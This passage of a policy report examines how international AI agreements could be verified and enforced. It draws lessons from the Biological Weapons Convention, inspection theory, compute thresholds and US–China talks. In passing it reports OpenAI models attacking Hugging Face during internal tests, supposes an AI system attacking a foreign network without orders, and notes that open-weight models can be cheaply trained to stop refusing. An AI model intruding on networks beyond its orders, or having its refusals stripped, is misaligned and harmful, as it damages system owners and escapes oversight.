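Officials who used any of these powers against open-weight models could face constitutional objections. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises Congress to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models.

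### Is use easier to verify?

Regulators can check how a domestic commercial service is used more easily than they can check for hidden training. The developer has logs, victims can complain, and a regulator can open an account and test the service. Much of this evidence disappears when the user runs a private copy. A bank can prove that someone stole its money, but its records may not show whether the thief was a person or a model, let alone which model.

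A rule on how AI is used is therefore easiest to verify when it forbids the harm itself, and much harder to verify when it forbids using AI for something that would be lawful without it. For example, two states might agree not to let AI choose military targets. A missile does the same damage whether a person or an AI chose the target, so the evidence of a violation would be inside a command centre, where neither state would admit inspectors.

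Evidence of use also comes late. A court can deal with fraud after the event, but a government that learns of an engineered pandemic from the first patients has lost its chance to prevent it. The American standard of the 1970s required detection in time to offset the danger. By that standard, monitoring use could be adequate for fraud but not for a pandemic.

### Investigating alleged biological attacks

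The main procedure for investigating the use of biological weapons is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reported uses of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement in 1988. Any member state can make a report. The Secretary-General decides whether to send a team, so no permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation.

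Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance. The team needs the host country's cooperation to reach the site, where it interviews witnesses, examines patients and collects samples. It keeps a record of everyone who handles each sample, and more than one laboratory can test the same material. The team then reports its findings to the Secretary-General.

The mechanism has never investigated an alleged biological attack, and its best-known case was chemical. UN inspectors were already in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013. The inspectors reached the area five days later and confirmed the use of sarin within a month. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

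Finding sarin was strong evidence of an attack because it does not occur in nature. Most pathogens do, so an investigator first has to rule out an ordinary outbreak. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials suspected careless food handlers. They learned it was deliberate about a year later, after the sect's leader accused some of his followers and investigators found a matching strain in the sect's laboratory.

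Even an obviously deliberate attack can be hard to trace, as with the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Genetic tests helped the FBI link the spores to a flask at an army laboratory, but many people had access to it. The FBI's main suspect killed himself in 2008 before trial, and a scientific review in 2011 concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. A genetic sequence can identify a strain's relatives, but not who released it or why. The map of deaths at Sverdlovsk did not settle the question of purpose either.

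An investigator of an AI attack may have better evidence if the model ran on its developer's computers, because the developer's logs could record each step. That depends on the developer keeping honest logs and handing them over. If the attacker ran a private copy, the investigator has only what the victim's systems recorded, and the attacker can delete much of that.

### Three cases that use-stage rules miss

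Someone who privately runs an open-weight model avoids nearly all the controls on a commercial service. The developer can't see the requests or close the account, and the user can train the model to stop refusing. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which this training cost less than $200 for one of Meta's models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right bottlenecks.

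Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, controls on a hosted model's most dangerous abilities may delay access to those abilities by only that long. After that, a government has to rely on criminal law, defence and physical bottlenecks such as DNA suppliers.

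A state's own use is harder still to control, because the police and courts that enforce use-stage rules work for the state. A government that uses a model for espionage or to prepare a biological attack will not prosecute itself, and it can run the model on its own computers, where no company sees the requests. The June executive order could increase the state's advantage over other users, since officials would get covered models first. States could still promise one another not to use AI in certain ways, as they did with biological weapons in 1925, but they would usually learn of a violation only from an attack or a leak.

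The last gap is harm before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during internal tests. Criminal law applies to computer intrusion at any stage, but it is hard to apply when no person meant to break in. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover this case because it extends to development. Officials could enforce it with court orders and demands for records within the United States, but not against a rival government's laboratory.

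## Responding to violations and reaching agreement

A government that finds evidence of cheating still has to convince others and decide how to respond. Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties consult one another about suspected problems, and under Article VI a party can complain to the UN Security Council. Parties have formally used these procedures three times, and no investigation followed.

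### Consultation and complaint

Article V itself sets no deadlines, but the parties added some at later review conferences, as Zanders explains in The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). A party sends its request to Britain, Russia or the United States, which keep the treaty's official records. Those three governments then have 30 days to hold a planning meeting and 60 days to hold a formal meeting open to every party.

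Cuba made the first request on 30 June 1997. An American anti-narcotics plane had crossed the island the previous October, and in December Cuban officials found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Cuba accused the plane's crew of releasing the insects. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and used a smoke generator to mark his position. At the formal meeting in August, Cuba asked for an investigation and the United States objected. Twelve governments later sent comments. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed.

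Neither government had asked for an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from, though not how they reached Cuba. Even so, Zanders thinks the procedure managed the conflict well, since both sides let the matter rest. Managing a conflict is useful, but it doesn't establish whether anyone broke the treaty.

The only other request came from Russia on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of forbidden work in Ukrainian laboratories that received American funding. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 parties attended and 42 gave national statements, but they reached no consensus on the outcome.

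Zanders writes in The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* that most of those who spoke rejected the accusations. The meeting could not record this as a finding, because it worked by consensus and both the accuser and the accused took part. Zanders would let a large majority decide instead. He accepts that such a vote would be a political judgement, and a powerful state could ignore it, but it would record how many governments found the evidence convincing.

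Russia took its complaint to the Security Council on 24 October 2022, the first time any party had used Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate and report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

| | Cuba, Article V | Russia, Article V | Russia, Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 30 June 1997 | 29 June 2022 | 24 October 2022 |
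| Outcome | 15 December 1997 | 9 September 2022 | 2 November 2022 |
| Result | No definitive conclusion | No consensus | 2 votes for, 3 against, 10 abstentions |

China and Russia voted for the commission, and Britain, France and the United States voted against it. All ten elected members abstained, so the proposal received only two of the nine votes it needed. Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), in *SC*, explained that her country did not want to set a bad precedent for future requests made in good faith. Several members had reportedly asked for a clearer mandate, but Russia did not add one. The Convention gives no guidance on how the Council should investigate, and the parties have never agreed on any.

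The UN's disarmament office told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia correctly answered that the office relied on Ukraine's own yearly reports and could not check them, but this is not evidence that such a programme existed.

It is unclear whether a permanent member could have vetoed the commission if nine members had supported it. Zanders infers from the Council president's wording that the vote was procedural, so the veto did not apply. The inference is weak because the proposal received two votes and would have failed under either rule.

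### The accusations still open

The United States and Russia each accuse the other of breaking the Convention. According to an American compliance report quoted in The Washington Times (2025), Russia's offensive programme "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. The United States has made a similar accusation against North Korea.

Russia has kept up its claims about laboratories in Ukraine. In May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced an investigation into American funding for 120 foreign laboratories, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), Russia's defence ministry said that documents her office released in June supported its case. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied diseases including plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health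 laboratories study dangerous pathogens too, so the map does not show a forbidden purpose. According to RT's *МИД* (2026), a Russian diplomat told a UN committee in October that Moscow was still waiting for American answers.

Even a government that is sure of a violation may hesitate to act. The American think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to protect a treaty by playing down violations and continuing to comply. The Soviet case partly supports this. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but President Bush did not raise Pasechnik's evidence when he met Gorbachev in 1989.

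Treaties with inspectors have also had trouble after a violation was discovered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors confirmed a breach, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The pressure had some effect, but Iran did not agree to new limits until 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then reduced its compliance.

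### What inspection can expose

Rival states rarely reach arms control agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. For a deal to last, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state could gain by attacking or by building up its own forces.

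Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The loss arises because the cheat loses its reward if the effort succeeds openly or is detected first.

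Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success each period, the monitor needs an 11% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the monitor needs a 71% chance of detecting it. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

The second condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. An inspector who checks a military base for one weapon may also learn how to attack the base. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely accept, no deal is possible.

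Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, fearing that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The explanation fits the later 1990s better than the years before 1995, when Iraq had a biological programme to hide. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a clearer example. Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, but governments could still limit battleships because spies could count them.

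Bans on biological weapons are hard to verify because a weapons programme can be small and look like civilian work. Inspectors therefore need a lot of access, which may expose defensive research. The United States cited this risk when it rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

The danger of inspecting an AI data centre depends on what else is in it. It might hold commercial secrets, intelligence analysis and military planning software. A government could move its military work elsewhere before inspectors arrived, but it would then have another large site that they could not enter. A rival could also use a full list of data centres to choose sabotage targets in a crisis. This risk is greater for small sites whose locations are secret than for the largest ones, which satellites can find anyway.

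### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this conflict to two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and each visit may reveal more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

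| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Limits checked by spying or restricted visits: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Close inspection possible: nuclear technology | Worst prospects: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones |

The idea has been tested on 24 technologies. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so nuclear inspectors need extensive access. States have accepted that access because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their military.

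Technologies can also change category. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles from the same sites with the same boosters, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two superpowers agreed on limits without inspectors. Satellites changed in the opposite direction as they became more capable and widely used, and both sides found a ban on anti-satellite weapons too hard to verify.

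Biotechnology has been in the worst category since the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s, yet states banned biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because the ban has serious verification problems. The case also shows a limit of the theory, because states may sign a ban they cannot verify if they place little value on the weapon, as the United States did in 1972.

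Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category too, and expect the obstacles to controlling its military uses to be insurmountable. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and governments will not want to reveal code that many other systems share. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, and accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

Their argument is strong against a ban on military AI alone. It is weaker against a compute threshold, which covers every large training run whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to tell a military model from a civilian one. Their data also exclude components such as microprocessors, so they did not test whether states could agree to limit chips. Inspections could still expose secrets under either kind of rule. Trusted clusters are one proposal for reducing that risk, because they would give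 inspectors only a "pass" or "fail".

### Detection time and advantage

How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on how long a cheating state needs to gain an advantage from it. Suppose they discover a violation three months after it begins. If the advantage takes two years to build, other states still have 21 months to respond. If it takes one month, the cheating state will have had the advantage for two months by the time inspectors discover the violation.

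The Convention's procedures would be too slow for many AI violations. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If a rival discovered the run on its first day and immediately requested a formal meeting like those under Article V, the meeting might open a month after the run finished. After requesting consultations, Russia waited 126 days just for the Security Council to vote on whether to start an investigation.

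Turning a finished model into an advantage takes time. A model that finds software flaws might be useful to an attacker within days, but redesigning weapons or reorganising an army around AI would take much longer. The time available to respond therefore depends on the capability as well as the training run.

A treaty can give other states more time to act on a violation by setting its compute limit well below the dangerous level. On 10,000 chips, a training run passes 10^24 FLOP after about three days but needs 290 days to reach 10^26. If the dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 leaves more than nine months between the breach and that capability. On 100,000 chips, it leaves only about four weeks. The margin also shrinks as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

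Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, some deal would always be possible, however quickly a state could arm. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

That assumes complying with the agreement does not slow a country's response to a violation. A country that had dismantled its data centres and let its researchers leave would take longer to catch up than one that had kept developing AI. A treaty that required chips to be switched off but left intact would reduce this risk for compliant countries, though a violator could also switch its chips back on.

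Some proposals would make the response faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the possibility of states holding digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that one government could stop another's work by withholding its key. This would require chips far more secure than today's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a harsher idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the data centres behind it. Neither method would work against an undiscovered site.

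### Would states choose restraint?

Koonin argues that self-interest would undermine an AI treaty even if states could verify it. He compares it with climate agreements. Governments have signed several since the 1990s, then withdrawn, revised their targets or let emissions rise, because the costs fall on identifiable groups at home while everyone shares the benefits. He thinks AI would be harder to govern by treaty because it also improves intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. He says democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional.

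He also doubts that voters would give up AI's benefits for long. Public anger about AI does not change his mind, because he thinks people are mostly angry about how companies and the police use AI, not about whether the United States should lead in developing it.

The climate comparison partly supports Koonin, because verification alone did not secure compliance even though outsiders can estimate a country's emissions fairly well. But nearly 200 states share the benefits of lower emissions, whereas only a few can train the most advanced models. Each of those few states would notice if another dropped out, and could stop complying in response.

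The argument from lost benefits depends on what a treaty forbids. A limit on training compute would let hospitals keep the models they already use. Finke expects AI to continue improving under such a limit through better data and algorithms. The loss would be the additional improvement that larger training runs could have brought. That loss could still be very large, but it is harder for voters to see than the loss of a tool they already have.

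The historian Niall Ferguson reaches a different conclusion in a companion paper from the same institution. As Koonin summarises it, Ferguson argues from the history of nuclear crises and arms control that the AI races between companies and between superpowers are extremely dangerous, so he wants a rapid move to détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs until the parties met several conditions. According to Finke, these include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong protections against misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious international development project under global monitoring.

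Koonin and Ferguson disagree mainly about what a government would gain by winning the race. If the winner gets a lasting military advantage, each side has a strong reason to cheat. If the winner might lose control of its own model, cheating also endangers the side that cheats, so restraint is in its interest. The leaders of both countries would have to accept the second view, because either country could restart the race alone.

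Nuclear history suggests that this kind of agreement takes time. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Hatz, argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. An earlier American plan for international control of nuclear technology failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve the American lead. An AI limit could meet the same objection. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Chinese leaders might think a freeze would lock in that lead, while American leaders might think it would give the lead away.

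Political upheaval can change such calculations. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. Russia's 1992 agreement to let American and British teams inspect its biological sites fits that pattern, but the visits had stalled by 1996, which shows that such openings can close.

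### How an agreement would end

States are more willing to sign a treaty they can leave, but an easy exit makes the treaty less useful. Finke compared the exit rules of eight sets of agreements. None defines conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. Most set a fixed term or let a state withdraw after giving notice.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
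|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | No party has withdrawn |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many parties do not recognise it |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear forces | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

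Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

He bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Short notice would let parties respond to such a country, but it would also help a party planning to break away. That party could legally build data centres for serving customers, announce its withdrawal, and start a forbidden training run the day the notice expired. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP 29 days later. To protect against that, the other parties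 would want longer notice, or a rule that inspections continue until the withdrawing state's next large run has ended.

A fixed term has a similar weakness. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a rapid expansion. Requiring the parties to agree on an extension also favours whichever state most wants to resume, because it can block one by refusing. Without an end date, a state that wanted to keep the limits after the danger had gone would have the advantage instead. Finke's plan is a reasonable compromise for a first agreement, when nobody yet knows which safety conditions to write down, but the parties would have to repeat the hardest negotiation within five years.

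### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments began to discuss some of these issues in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

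The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Without a text, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. Even a precise version would restrict only how AI is used, which outsiders could hardly check, and both countries could still train and hold any model they liked.

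The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for formal arms control on military AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. If an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders, a direct channel would let the two governments talk within hours instead of waiting up to 60 days for a formal meeting. The government whose network was attacked would still need its own evidence to judge whether the other's explanation was true.
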